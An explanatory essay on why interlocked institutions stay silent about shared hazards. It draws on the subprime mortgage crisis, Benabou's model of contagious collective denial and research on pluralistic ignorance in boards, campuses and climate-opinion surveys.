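# Why Interlocked Institutions Avoid Admitting a Shared Hazard

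## What it means for institutions not to admit a shared hazard

A shared hazard is a danger that several institutions face or create together, so that one institution's failure or admission affects the others. Banks that hold the same kind of bad loan share a hazard, as do companies that sell the same harmful product. The institutions closest to such a hazard are often slow to name it publicly, even while their own staff write about it privately. The problem is worst among interlocked institutions, meaning organisations tied by loans, shareholdings, supply contracts, fees, joint bodies or a common reputation. Acknowledging a hazard here means saying publicly that it exists or matters.

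### Subprime mortgages in 2006 and 2007

Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. In the years before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, Wall Street firms pooled thousands of these loans and sold claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The top tranche was paid first and usually had the highest rating, AAA. The firms then pooled lower tranches from many deals into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and obtained AAA ratings for their upper tranches too. Banks, rating agencies, insurers and supervisors were all involved in this process, and each had a reason not to speak up when the loans began to fail.

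Between July and mid-October 2007, Citigroup told investors that its investment bank had $13 billion or less of subprime exposure. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), charged Citigroup with misleading investors and put the real figure at more than $50 billion. The smaller number left out the "super-senior" tranches of CDOs, supposedly the safest, and certain guarantees to buyers of the CDOs' short-term debt. Citigroup's internal tallies had included both since April. It disclosed the rest in November, after the assets had lost value, and later paid $75 million without admitting or denying the charges.

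The rating agencies took their fees from the firms whose securities they rated. In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, delivered at a Senate hearing on the agencies, Levin (2010) reported that the top three doubled their revenue between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion a year. In July 2006 one of them, Standard & Poor's (S&P), revised its model to require a 40 percent larger cushion against losses under BBB-rated subprime securities. S&P chose not to rerun the model on securities it had already rated. Doing so would probably have meant downgrades and angry clients. Moody's made the same choice. CNNMoney (2010) printed an email from that December in which an S&P employee hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

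American International Group (AIG) had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond fails, on the top layers of CDOs. On 5 December 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit that sold them, told investors that the swaps had lost about $1.5 billion in value. He did not disclose two adjustments, without which the loss would have been $5.9 billion, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *AIG Statement Summary* (2010). AIG revealed the adjustments on 11 February 2008, and its shares fell 11.7 percent.

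Supervisors also relied on fees from the banks they oversaw. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the budget of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A separate *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010), on bank regulators, quotes the office's director calling the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent".

The hazard was shared because honest pricing by one firm caused losses at others. Goldman Sachs began marking down its mortgage securities in December 2006, and its valuations eventually fell well below those of other firms. Dealers surveyed one another's prices, and lenders used those prices to decide how much collateral to demand. In May 2007 Goldman's chief risk officer, Craig Broderick, warned colleagues that further markdowns would hurt clients too, and proposed identifying the most vulnerable ones. *Early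 2007*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, links Goldman's marks to the collapse of two Bear Stearns hedge funds in June and a collateral demand on AIG in July. When Moody's and S&P finally downgraded hundreds of subprime securities that month, the market for them, in Levin's account, dried up overnight.

### Ties between institutions

Credit is the most obvious tie between institutions. Some of the banks that lent to the Bear Stearns funds had also sold them the securities that were now going bad, so these lenders were judging their own products. Shareholders were often lenders too. Merrill Lynch, for example, owned part of a subprime lender, Ownit Mortgage Solutions, and also financed its loans. Supply tied together firms along the whole chain. Washington Mutual and its subprime arm turned at least $77 billion of subprime loans into securities between 2000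 and 2007, and the firms downstream depended on that supply.

Rating agencies depended on fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. In an August 2006 email collected by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, someone at S&P complained of people "so beholden to their top issuers for revenue" that they had developed a kind of Stockholm syndrome. Institutions were also linked through joint bodies, such as the consortium of securities firms that chose the contents of the ABX, an index investors used to gauge confidence in subprime bonds. A joint body can spread bad news among its members, or give them a place to agree on what none of them will say.

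A shared reputation is harder to see on paper. Bear Stearns had no legal duty to rescue its hedge funds, yet it lent heavily to save one of them. Letting the fund fail would have let down lenders that Bear dealt with every day, and the failure of anything bearing its name could have made investors doubt the firm itself. S&P had a similar worry. Levin found more than a year of internal emails in which S&P employees anticipated that retesting old CDOs would lower public confidence in its CDO ratings generally.

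### Five reasons for silence

From outside, silence looks much the same whatever lies behind it. There are at least five possible reasons, and they leave different traces.

Sometimes an institution doesn't admit a hazard because nobody there knew about it. In that case, candid internal mail should contain no warnings, there should be no unusual trades, and people should be surprised when the hazard strikes. Later testimony is weaker evidence, because people questioned after a disaster have a reason to claim ignorance. In a large firm, "nobody knew" often turns out to mean that some parts of the firm knew and others did not. AIG's chief executive, finance chief and chief risk officer all told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that until July 2007 they had not known a basic term of the swaps, which required AIG to hand over collateral if the insured bonds merely fell in price. Cassano,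 his chief salesman and the buyers knew. The chief executive, Martin Sullivan, also said he learned of the undisclosed adjustment to the December valuation in February 2008. That is hard to reconcile with notes AIG's auditors took at a meeting he attended on 29 November 2007, which record Cassano raising the adjustment, though without a settled figure.

A second possibility is that people saw the warning signs and honestly discounted them. Their own home purchases are good evidence here, because people who foresaw the crash should have sold before it or at least avoided buying more. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used public records to trace the home purchases and sales of people who attended the largest securitisation industry conference in 2006, mostly mid-level managers. They compared these managers with stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders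 and lawyers who did not practise property law. In 2004–2006 the managers increased their exposure to housing, particularly through second homes and moves to more expensive ones, and they did significantly worse than the comparison groups. However, they were not subprime borrowers, so their purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans, and some may have hedged in ways that property records do not show.

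The firms' own holdings also support this view. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, AIG and others kept the supposedly safest tranches because, in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's words, they "had believed their own models". *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) cites research by Foote and colleagues showing that bank analysts understood fairly well what a fall in house prices would do to these securities, but gave such a fall very low odds. In collective denial, members of a group discount bad news partly because the others do, and Bénabou's paper offers a formal model of how this spreads.

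In a third case people have doubts, but each thinks they are the only one. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Pluralistic ignorance* (Halbesleben and Buckley, 2004) traces the idea to the social psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s and defines it as holding one opinion while wrongly believing that others hold the opposite. The best evidence is a private survey that asks people what they think and what they suppose their colleagues think. Emails are less useful because people who write about their worries rarely mention what they think everyone else believes. At AIG, the emails are evidence against this explanation. In July 2005 Andrew Forster, an executive in Cassano's unit, wrote to the unit's chief salesman that "everyone we have talked to says they are worried" about deals heavy with high-risk mortgages. A sudden rush of talk after one disclosure is another possible sign.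 The hedge fund manager Jim Chanos told the commission that when banks began publishing more detail about their hard-to-value assets in spring 2007, "it was as if someone rang a bell". But people may have learned something new from the figures.

Institutions may also stay silent strategically, when people know of the hazard but judge that disclosing it would do them more harm than good. The most convincing evidence is a document in which someone states the harm they expect. In September 2006 an S&P employee reported that the head of the agency's surveillance group was seeing losses on some loans from the high 40s to the low 50s in percent. The employee would have loved to publish the data but thought it "maybe too much of a powder keg". At AIG, Forster explained in 2007 that he would not buy mortgage bonds even at a steep discount because a purchase would set a price that accountants would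 then apply to everything similar AIG held. "We can't mark any of our positions, and obviously that's what saves us," he said. The timing of disclosure is weaker evidence. Citigroup's admission came only after the losses did, which looks strategic, but its internal documents also described the omitted assets as bearing little risk of default, so some of the people involved may have thought them not worth mentioning.

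Finally, rivals may agree to keep quiet. Proving such an agreement takes minutes, letters or witnesses, because firms with the same incentives will behave alike without any pact. In the mortgage case, *The Madness*, another chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes an understanding about trading, but nothing in it shows the banks agreeing to hide what they knew. SEC attorneys told the commission of a "gentleman's agreement" across Wall Street, which the chapter summarises as "you buy my BBB tranche and I'll buy yours". The practice kept up the appearance of demand after most outside investors had left.

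Reasons for silence can also be mixed within one firm, or even one person. On a Sunday in April 2007 Matthew Tannin, who helped run the Bear Stearns funds, emailed his partner Ralph Cioffi from a personal account that if their analysts' numbers were right they should close the funds. The following Wednesday he told investors, "we're very comfortable with exactly where we are". Cioffi had meanwhile moved some of his own money out of one of the funds. Prosecutors interpreted this as fraud, but the criminal trial ended in acquittal on all charges. The correct interpretation matters because the remedies differ. Publishing the results of a private survey could quickly end pluralistic ignorance, but it would teach nothing to people who stay silent because speaking would harm them.

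### Cohen, Zerubavel and Janis

Three writers on group silence each describe part of this. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word "groupthink" with a 1972 study of US foreign policy decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Bénabou lists Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink, among them an illusion of invulnerability, direct pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity. The first belongs with sincere discounting and the last two with pluralistic ignorance, so Janis's groupthink covers at least two of the five reasons. Later researchers criticised his reading of the historical episodes. He was also describing policymakers who worked together, whereas the staff of a bank, a rating agency and a regulator work in separate organisations.

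*The Elephant in the Room* (2006), by the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, is about open secrets, which everyone present knows and nobody mentions. Zerubavel argues that such silence takes cooperation, because when one person avoids the subject, the others must avoid noticing the avoidance. They don't need to agree to this explicitly.

*States of Denial* (2001), by the sociologist Stanley Cohen, deals mainly with atrocities and suffering, but its terms also apply well to institutions that share a hazard. Cohen separated literal denial (it is not happening), interpretive denial (it is happening, but it is not what you call it) and implicatory denial (it is happening, but it has no implications for us). Implicatory denial is easy to miss because the person doing it admits all the facts.

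### Admitting a hazard and acting on it

An acknowledgement is general when the speaker says a hazard exists, and specific when the speaker names their own exposure or contribution. In March 2007 the Federal Reserve chairman, Ben Bernanke, made a general and reassuring statement when he told Congress that the effects of the subprime trouble seemed "likely to be contained". A month earlier HSBC, then the largest US subprime lender, had made a specific one when it announced a large increase in the money it was setting aside for losses. Specific statements can still mislead. Citigroup's figure of $13 billion for its own subprime exposure left out more than $40 billion.

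Acknowledgement and action come apart in both directions. Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision wrote up Washington Mutual's poor lending every year from 2004 to 2008, and told its managers and board. The office took its first formal enforcement action on 7 September 2008, less than three weeks before it closed the bank. This is close to Cohen's implicatory denial. Goldman did the opposite: from December 2006 its executives cut the firm's own mortgage exposure while its sales staff went on creating and selling mortgage securities to clients. (Goldman's president later testified that the firm lost money on mortgages over the crisis and "did not bet against our clients".)

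The investment manager PIMCO did both. It announced that it would manage no new CDOs, in part because the quality of the underlying mortgage securities was deteriorating, and Scott Simon, one of its managing directors, told an industry conference that the agencies' rating methods were too lax. An executive at Maxim Group, a rival, answered that pulling out of a viable deal for moral reasons was "a cop-out". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments, and the other six fell to junk ratings.

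### The hindsight problem

Hindsight can make the hazard look more obvious than it was before the crash. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that people in charge "ignored or discounted" the warnings. But it also acknowledged that there had been at least a debate about whether a housing bubble existed, and *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) includes 126 pages of dissenting views. Before the crash, an international forum of banking, securities and insurance regulators had looked for hidden concentrations of risk created by credit derivatives and found no evidence of them. Cheng and colleagues say it is possible that someone who weighed all the available information rationally would still have missed the bubble.

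Silence about a risk is not denial if informed people honestly disputed that risk at the time. An investigator who ignores this will see denial where there was only disagreement. A fair test uses only the information people had then, including the views of informed outsiders with nothing at stake, and separates forecasts from facts. Whether house prices would fall across the whole country was a forecast that reasonable people got wrong, but Citigroup's subprime holdings in the summer of 2007, which ran to billions of dollars, were a fact recorded in the bank's own files.

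## How denial spreads among people whose fates are tied

Sincere denial of bad news is harder to explain among the staff of many firms at once than in one person, because any of them could have checked the same figures. Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, argues that when other people's decisions affect your future, their refusal to face bad news makes the truth worse for you, and therefore harder to accept.

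Denial can spread without pressure to conform or anyone hiding information. Everybody in the model sees the same news, and nobody learns anything by watching the others. In standard herding models, by contrast, people follow the crowd because they suspect it knows something they don't, which can be sensible.

### The model step by step

Imagine a group of traders who all work in a bank's subprime business. They all see the same news about the business, which is good with probability q and bad with probability 1−q. The business is worth θH after good news and only θL after bad news.

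Each trader then decides whether to accept bad news or deny it by explaining it away, avoiding thinking about it or forgetting it. Denial may itself impose a small burden, m, such as the strain of avoiding certain colleagues or documents.

Next, each trader decides whether to keep buying. Buying (e = 1) costs c, and stopping (e = 0) costs nothing. While they wait for the outcome, the traders feel hope or dread about it. The parameter s measures how much these feelings matter relative to the outcome itself.

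Finally, the business pays each trader

θ[αe(own) + (1−α)e(others)]

where e(others) is the average choice of the other traders. The share of the payoff that depends on a trader's own choice is α, and the share that depends on everyone else's is 1−α. A discount factor, δ, makes later payoffs count for less.

Denial therefore preserves hope but leads to a bad decision. Bénabou assumes that a trader with no news would buy, and that one who was sure of the bad news would stop buying.

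### A worked example

Let θH = 1, θL = −1, q = 0.9, c = 0.3, δ = 1, s = 0.7 and α = 0.5, with m close to zero. Bad news has just arrived.

Suppose first that the other traders all accept the news and stop buying. A trader who also stops gets 0. A trader who denies the news pays 0.3 to buy, loses 0.5 when the business fails, and before then enjoys hope worth 0.7. The total is −0.10, so the trader does better by accepting the news.

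Now suppose the others all deny the news and keep buying. Our trader will lose 0.5 from their purchases whatever she does. If she accepts the news, she also dreads the loss beforehand, which lowers her total by another 0.35, to −0.85. If she joins in the denial, she pays 0.3, loses 1 when the business fails, and gains 0.56 from hope, for a total of −0.74. Her hope is worth less than 0.7 because someone who habitually denies bad news can't fully trust her own optimism, so she gives the good outcome only its original probability of 90 percent. Denial is now better for her than realism by 0.11.

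| | Others face facts | Others deny |
|---|---|---|
| Trader faces facts | 0 | −0.85 |
| Trader denies | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| Gain from denying | −0.10 | +0.11 |

Everyone would be better off if they all faced facts, but a single trader who does so alone only makes herself more miserable.

A trader who worked alone (α = 1) would bear the whole loss from her own purchases. Denial would give her at most 0.7 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.60, compared with 0 for realism, so she would never choose it. For traders who are tied together, the outcome depends on how closely. With these numbers, if the others' choices account for only 40 percent of each trader's payoff, denial collapses even when everybody starts in it. If they account for slightly more than 60 percent, realism collapses instead.

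### When both outcomes are stable

The general formula for the gain from denying is

−m − δ[c − (δ+s)αθL] + δsr[(1−α)λθL + θH − θL]

Here λ is the share of other people who face facts, and r is the probability that a person in denial assigns to the good outcome. The term δ[c − (δ+s)αθL] is the loss from acting by mistake, and the term multiplied by r is the extra hope.

The important term is (1−α)λθL. If θL is negative, so that other people's mistaken optimism hurts you, the gain from denying rises as fewer of them accept the bad news. If θL is positive, their optimism helps you, which makes the news less bad and gives you less reason to deny it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. His example of helpful optimism is a bank whose employees make ordinary mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession. His examples of harmful optimism include Lehman Brothers,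 Citigroup and AIG.

Setting the formula to zero gives two thresholds for s. Realism is stable as long as s is no higher than (m/δ + c − δαθL)/θH, which is 0.80 in the example. Denial is stable as long as s is at least (m/δ + c − δαθL)/(αθL + q(θH−θL)), which is about 0.62. Any s between them, such as 0.7, allows both outcomes. For this overlap to exist, the threshold for denial must be the lower one, and rearranging gives

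(1−q)(θH−θL) < (1−α)(−θL)

The left side is the part of the temptation to deny that doesn't depend on other people. The right side is the loss you suffer from other people's denial. In the example the two sides are 0.2 and 0.5, so the condition holds comfortably.

Based on this condition, Bénabou suggests looking for collective denial around new and complex products that usually make money but occasionally cause disaster, and in groups whose members can't easily leave. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never moved their money out, though they could have at nearly any point.

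A large enough threat can end denial. In the example, if θL falls from −1 to −2, the gain from denying when others deny drops from +0.11 to −0.11. But in the model, when fates are very closely tied, worse news can also make denial easier to sustain, because the damage that the others are doing becomes even more painful to think about.

### Leaders, markets and dissenters

So far everyone has had the same influence on everyone else. Bénabou also considers a manager whose mistakes could put workers out of work, while the workers' mistakes do the manager little harm. The workers' willingness to face facts then depends heavily on the manager's, but the manager's hardly depends on theirs. If the manager is in full denial, so are the workers. The workers can influence the manager only when both sides are already partly in denial. A small mortgage lender that sells all its loans to one large bank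 is in a similar position to the workers, though the paper doesn't model firms this way.

The spread of denial is harder to explain in markets. Normally, if other investors are too optimistic and build or buy too much, the price will fall, so a sensible investor should do less. That changes when investors already hold a lot of something they can't sell. Suppose an investor holds ten units that would be worth 100 each in good times. After bad news, each will be worth 60 if other investors stop and 40 if they carry on. The others' optimism makes one more unit worth 20 less, but it also raises the loss the investor would have to admit on the existing ten from 400 to 600. When existing holdings are large enough, the wish to avoid admitting that loss outweighs the lower value of buying more, and everyone keeps buying until the crash.

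This version of the model explains how denial could spread between firms whose staff never meet, since each firm's purchases lower the value of what the others hold. It depends on assets being hard to sell, and the banks held many such assets. In the second quarter of 2007, according to figures Bénabou cites, assets with readily available market prices made up 36 percent of Lehman's balance sheet and 18 percent of Bear Stearns's. Once large losses are unavoidable, a regulator whose career depends on the outcome also has a reason to believe things will end well, and so may not take steps that would limit the damage. The model also assumes that nobody can bet on a fall in prices, but by 2006 some investors were doing so in the subprime market.

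People may also avoid bad news by not looking for it in the first place. In another version of the model, people prefer to learn their fate later. If your colleagues' ignorance leads them to take risks that fall on you, finding out becomes more frightening, and you too may prefer not to know. This may describe a bank that never examines the loans behind its securities better than an explanation based on forgetting does.

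The model also implies that a group's attitude to dissenters will change over time. Before any news arrives, each trader in the worked example can expect to be 0.2 worse off on average in a group that will deny bad news than in one that will face it. Part of this loss comes in good times, because people who know that their group suppresses bad news can't fully enjoy good news. They should therefore be willing to pay for rules that protect whistleblowers or a free press. But once they have bought, a dissenter can't undo the purchases and can only replace hope worth 0.56 with dread worth −0.70, so the group will refuse to listen or will punish the dissenter.

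The problem is worse if people care a great deal about hope. With these numbers, once s is above about 1.6, every member would rather not hear the bad news, even while there is time to act on it. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Protection for dissent is still worth having, but the group has to set it up before the protection is needed.

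### Evidence from the laboratory

Good experimental evidence supports the individual part of the model. Bénabou describes two studies, by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, in which people received several rounds of accurate information about how they ranked on an IQ test and earned money for stating their beliefs accurately. In both, people adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and closer to the correct amount after good news. A significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. When the experimenters assigned ranks at random, the bias disappeared, which suggests that it depends on people caring about the answer.

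Money can have a similar effect. Mayraz assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately, but their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain.

None of these experiments tests whether denial is contagious, because one person's mistakes did not harm anyone else. When he published the model, Bénabou wrote that there was no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market. An experimenter could probably test the model in a laboratory by giving a group the same bad news and varying whether each member's mistaken optimism harms or helps the others. If the model is right, optimism should spread when it does harm and fade when it helps. If people simply like to agree with others, it would spread either way.

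### What Wall Street's own money suggests

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence about beliefs comes from people risking their own money. Cheng and colleagues studied the home purchases of 400 securitisation managers, 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers. Their study is especially useful because a manager's house is separate from any incentives at work.

In 2005, the managers sold 2.4 homes per hundred homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. They also bought 12.1 second or more expensive homes per hundred, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the gap in purchases was 6.8 per hundred with the analysts and 3.7 with the lawyers, though the gap with the lawyers could be due to chance.

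Between 2000 and 2010 the managers' housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts'. About 2.7 points came from the trades they made after 2000, and the rest from the homes they started with. The managers did slightly worse than the lawyers, but that difference could be chance. So the study gives strong evidence that these managers were not secretly expecting a crash, and weaker evidence that they were more deluded than other well-paid people.

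The managers' bonuses had grown, so Cheng and colleagues checked whether they were simply enjoying the money while it lasted. If so, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes than the other groups did, but there was no clear sign of this. The typical loan stayed near 80 percent of the purchase price throughout, so the managers didn't shift more of the risk to their lenders either.

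Two comparisons among the managers fit the idea that people with more at stake were more hopeful. Managers at firms that issued securities lost about 6 points more from their trades than those who worked for investors. Managers at the firms whose shares fell most did 6.7 points worse than those at the firms whose shares held up best. But some managers probably sold at bad moments because they had lost their jobs, and the sharpest job losses may well have been at the worst-hit firms. The study also can't show whether the managers caught their optimism from colleagues.

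Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, look at the firms instead. Their best exhibit for the optimism inside the banks is a Lehman Brothers report from August 2005, which forecast losses on a pool of subprime loans under five scenarios:

| House prices | Probability given | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
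| Growth slows to 5% by end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The expected loss, weighted by these probabilities, is about 6 percent. By 2012 the forecast loss on comparable loans was about 22 percent. Lehman's analysts understood the link between house prices and losses quite well, but gave the worst case only a 5 percent chance. They gave more than twice that probability to growth of 8 or 11 percent a year, although real house prices had risen by less than 1 percent a year between 1890 and 2004. JPMorgan's analysts stayed optimistic well into 2007, after prices had begun to fall.

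The firms also kept much of the risk. Of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives were major investors in the two hedge funds that failed in 2007. Outsiders made the biggest profits. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages, earned $15 billion by betting against subprime securities. He and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini had noticed that house prices would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to their historical trend, which anyone at Lehman could also have worked out.

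Yet some of the failure had little to do with hope. In 2005, mortgage analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB-rated layers of subprime deals. Meanwhile, UBS was issuing and buying CDOs made of those layers. As Foote and colleagues explain, the analysts who valued CDOs worked separately and used a different method. They looked at how often BBB layers had run into trouble together in the past, which was hardly ever, because house prices had not fallen nationwide in their data. Investors eventually lost money on fewer than 10 percent of the AAA securities made directly from 2006 mortgages, but on about 90 percent of the AAA layers of that year's CDOs. The two groups at UBS didn't compare notes, perhaps because nobody listened to the mortgage analysts or because those analysts had no incentive to speak up.

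### Moral hazard and honest mistakes

The main alternative to collective denial as an explanation is moral hazard, which means taking risks because somebody else will bear the losses. On this view, people on Wall Street knew the loans were bad and passed them on. But firms and managers kept much of the risk themselves, which is strong evidence against moral hazard as a complete explanation. Foote and colleagues calculate that if a later US rule requiring lenders to keep 5 percent of the risk had applied to every subprime loan made in 2006 and 2007, the lenders would have lost about $14 billion in total. Without the rule, at least eight firms each lost more than that.

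Still, moral hazard probably contributed. Cheng and colleagues cite extensive research showing that lenders screened subprime borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans. An executive can be both optimistic about house prices and careless about borrowers, and each makes the other worse. Keeping risky securities isn't always a sign of faith in them either, since research that Foote and colleagues discuss concludes that banks kept some to convince buyers of their quality. None of this evidence is about disclosure. A bank may sincerely expect prices to recover and still hide its current losses because revealing them would harm it.

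The usual cure for moral hazard is to make people share in the losses, for example by paying them in company stock. In Bénabou's model this could backfire, because it ties employees more closely to decisions that others in the firm make. Lehman's staff owned nearly a third of the company, and Bear Stearns's employees held about 30 percent of theirs until the last day.

Honest forecasting error is much harder to rule out. House prices had not recently fallen nationwide, and academic economists with no mortgage securities to protect disagreed about whether prices were too high. The lawyers and analysts Cheng and colleagues studied also traded their homes badly, and on average would have done better keeping what they owned in 2000. Much of the optimism about housing seems to have been common to many professions. Optimists may also have been more likely to choose careers in mortgage finance,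 in which case managers who were already optimistic would look as if their jobs had deluded them.

To show denial, a study would need to find that people responded less to bad news than to good news of equal strength, and that the gap grew with their stake in the outcome. To show contagion, it would also need to compare similar people who depended on their colleagues' decisions to different degrees. Neither the house purchases nor the Lehman forecasts can do this. Bénabou points out that some decision-makers ignored private, credible warnings, including those that Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave its chairman, Alan Greenspan. This suggests denial, but busy officials hear many warnings, most of which turn out to be wrong.

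The model also can't predict which outcome a particular firm will reach, because it allows two stable outcomes under the same conditions. Goldman Sachs faced the same market as Citigroup but cut its exposure early. Perhaps its leaders cared less about hope or had less to lose by facing facts, or perhaps somebody there happened to win an argument. Foote and colleagues likewise say that economists don't know why bubbles start. The model needs a believable story about rising prices to begin with, but it adds a reason why people who depend on one another might go on believing that story after the evidence has turned against it.

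## How doubts stay hidden when each person thinks they are alone

The traders in Bénabou's model stay calm because they have convinced themselves that the bad news is wrong. In pluralistic ignorance, people keep their doubts but hide them because each wrongly believes that hardly anyone else shares them. A group can then continue for years with a practice that most of its members would gladly drop.

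### From Allport to student drinking

Floyd Allport wrote in 1924 about an "illusion of universality of opinions". He reasoned that people need to know what their peers usually think and do, but have to infer it from limited and sometimes misleading evidence. Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a research review, describes what Katz learned from a survey of college students. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to keep minorities out, thinking the other members objected.

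Psychologists then largely neglected the idea for fifty years. Sociologists used it to argue that many white Americans who had stopped believing in segregation went along with it because they assumed most other white people still believed in it. Halbesleben and Buckley observed that management researchers took up the idea only much later.

The best-known modern research on this is a set of four studies of undergraduates' attitudes to drinking on campus, reported by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller in 1993. Students typically believed that the average student was more comfortable with drinking than they were, so they were overestimating how comfortable their peers felt. Over a semester, the men's own attitudes moved towards this mistaken norm, though the women's did not. Students who felt most out of step also felt more alienated from campus life. The change among the men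 suggests that people who think they are alone in their doubts may eventually lose them and adopt a view that few of them held at first.

### How silence comes to look like conviction

The Stanford Social Innovation Review reported a typical case from Denver in the mid-1990s. A small public health charity wanted the city to legalise needle exchanges, which help to prevent the spread of HIV, but the city council refused. One outspoken board member urged the charity to break the law and run an exchange anyway. The vice president, Mary Seawell, and the rest of the board were uncomfortable, but they sat through months of planning meetings without objecting. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," Seawell said. When she finally spoke up, several others quickly agreed with her. The row that followed with the outspoken member started the decline that ended the charity.

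In cases like this, people keep their doubts to themselves because objecting looks risky. Their colleagues take the silence for conviction, which makes objecting look even riskier, so the doubters stay quiet at the next meeting too.

People misread one another's silence. Suppose a director thinks that any given colleague is as likely to be worried as content, and that contented colleagues never object. If she knows that worried colleagues speak up only one time in ten, a colleague's silence raises her estimate of the chance that he is content from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If she believes that they speak up nine times in ten, the same silence raises it to 91 percent. Her logic is sound in both cases, and Bjerring and colleagues have argued that people in a state of pluralistic ignorance can be quite rational. In the second case, she has misjudged how reluctant other people are to speak,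 although her own behaviour should have given her a clue.

Miller and another psychologist, Cathy McFarland, described the same error in lecture halls. Students who are lost don't ask questions because they fear looking stupid, but they assume that classmates who don't raise their hands have understood. Something similar can happen when several people witness an emergency. Each is alarmed, sees the others doing nothing, and concludes that it can't be serious. Someone who witnesses an emergency alone is more likely to help.

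### Company boards

In 2005 James Westphal and Michael Bednar published a survey of outside directors at more than 200 mid-sized public companies. Outside directors don't work for the company and are supposed to judge its strategy independently. Westphal and Bednar found that directors of struggling firms tended to underestimate how far their colleagues shared their doubts about the strategy, and usually didn't mention those doubts if nobody else was voicing any. Their silence kept other directors quiet, and the firm persisted with a poor strategy.

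The problem was worst on boards that had few friendships among their members and whose members differed in gender, education or work background. This fits poorly with Janis's account of groupthink, in which close-knit groups suppress doubt. Benoît Monin, a Stanford psychologist who studies pluralistic ignorance, called this finding the most thought-provoking part of the research. A director is probably more willing to sound out a friend, and a friend's worried look is easier to read. Monin and the two researchers agreed that social ties can either encourage doubters or silence them, and that nobody had worked out when each happens.

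Directors of a failing company might like to claim that they had doubts all along, which would inflate the number of secret doubters but wouldn't obviously explain why friendships made a difference. Even so, fear of embarrassment is well documented. In a 1989 survey by Lorsch and MacIver, 49 percent of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand, and a main reason was that they didn't want their peers to think them incompetent or uninformed.

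Westphal suggests remedies that are easy to carry out. Boards can teach members about pluralistic ignorance, appoint a devil's advocate, or have everyone anonymously write down a strategy's pros and cons for the leader to read aloud.

The same error may occur between firms. *Misperceiving the Beliefs of Others* examines how security analysts, who publish forecasts and recommendations on companies' shares, reacted when companies announced plans to buy back their own stock. It argues that analysts privately doubted whether the plans reflected well on a company's prospects but underestimated how many other analysts felt the same, so they issued more positive forecasts and recommendations than their own views justified. Analysts who often talked to one another were less prone to the mistake. Security analysts are more like the rating agency staff of 2006 than students are, because they published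 professional judgements that investors relied on.

### Guessing what the public thinks about climate change

People in a large population can't watch one another's faces as directors can, so they have to judge opinion from whoever is most visible. Surveys about climate change show how badly they do this. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans to estimate how many of their fellow citizens worried about climate change or backed particular policies. They compared the answers with national polls from the same year, which had used the same wording for the policies.

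| | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | 67% | 37% |
| Support building renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Depending on the question, between 79 and 88 percent of people guessed too low. Residents of every state did so, as did Democrats, although Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower. The party gap probably reflects false consensus, the habit of assuming that other people agree with you. False consensus and pluralistic ignorance can easily occur together, because people's guesses may lean towards their own opinions while nearly all of them are too low.

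Sparkman and colleagues found preliminary evidence that living among conservatives and following conservative news made the error larger. They also point out that people's beliefs about public opinion can be decades out of date, particularly when laws have not yet changed to match current opinion.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. In 2021 and 2022 the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of their compatriots would. Worldwide, 69 percent said they would, but the average guess was 43 percent, and it was too low in all 125 countries. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, asked 3,653 people in 11 countries about beliefs instead of money. People underestimated the share of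 their compatriots who thought humans were at least partly responsible for climate change, by between 7.5 points (Indonesia) and 20.8 points (Brazil).

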